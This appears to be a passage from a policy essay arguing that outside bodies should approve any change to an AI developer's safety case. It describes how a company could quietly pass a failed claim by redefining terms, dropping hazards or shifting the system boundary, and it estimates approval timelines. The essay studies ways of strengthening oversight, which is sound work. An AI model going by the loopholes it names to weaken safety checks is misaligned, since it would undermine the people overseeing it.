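Rittel and Webber give the better reason for involving outsiders. They argue that a society with many different interests has no undisputed public good, so policies can't be simply correct or false. The developer's staff may know more than an outside body about how a model works, but how much risk the public should bear isn't a technical question. The staff have no special authority to answer it for people who will never be their customers.

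The rule has to cover more than the number in the standard. In the backup example, the limit stayed at one in 1,000 and the company changed only a definition. It could get the same result by dropping a hazard, or by moving the system boundary so that customers became responsible for their own backups. The rule should therefore require approval for any change that would let a failed claim pass. Developers should be free to add a hazard or tighten a limit at once, since waiting would only prolong the danger. Even these changes can do harm, because a tighter filter may keep security professionals from fixing real flaws, but that harm is easier to reverse than a catastrophe.

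Approval also takes time. The agency consulted the public on its draft from April to July 2009, held 15 local workshops and public meetings, and published the final plan in November 2012. No AI company would wait three years, but if an outside panel could decide in six weeks, the invented safety case would need six and a half months of work instead of five. If capability doubled every four months, the developer would have to start halfway through month two, at about 1.3 times today's capability. If it doubled every three months, the developer would have to start two weeks before the first model went on sale.

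The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the FDA can block a change, but no outside body has that power over most AI models. Evaluators such as Apollo and METR can publish their objections, and a company could promise not to loosen a standard when they object. But until someone outside the company can block the change, the company can withdraw that promise just as it can change the standard.
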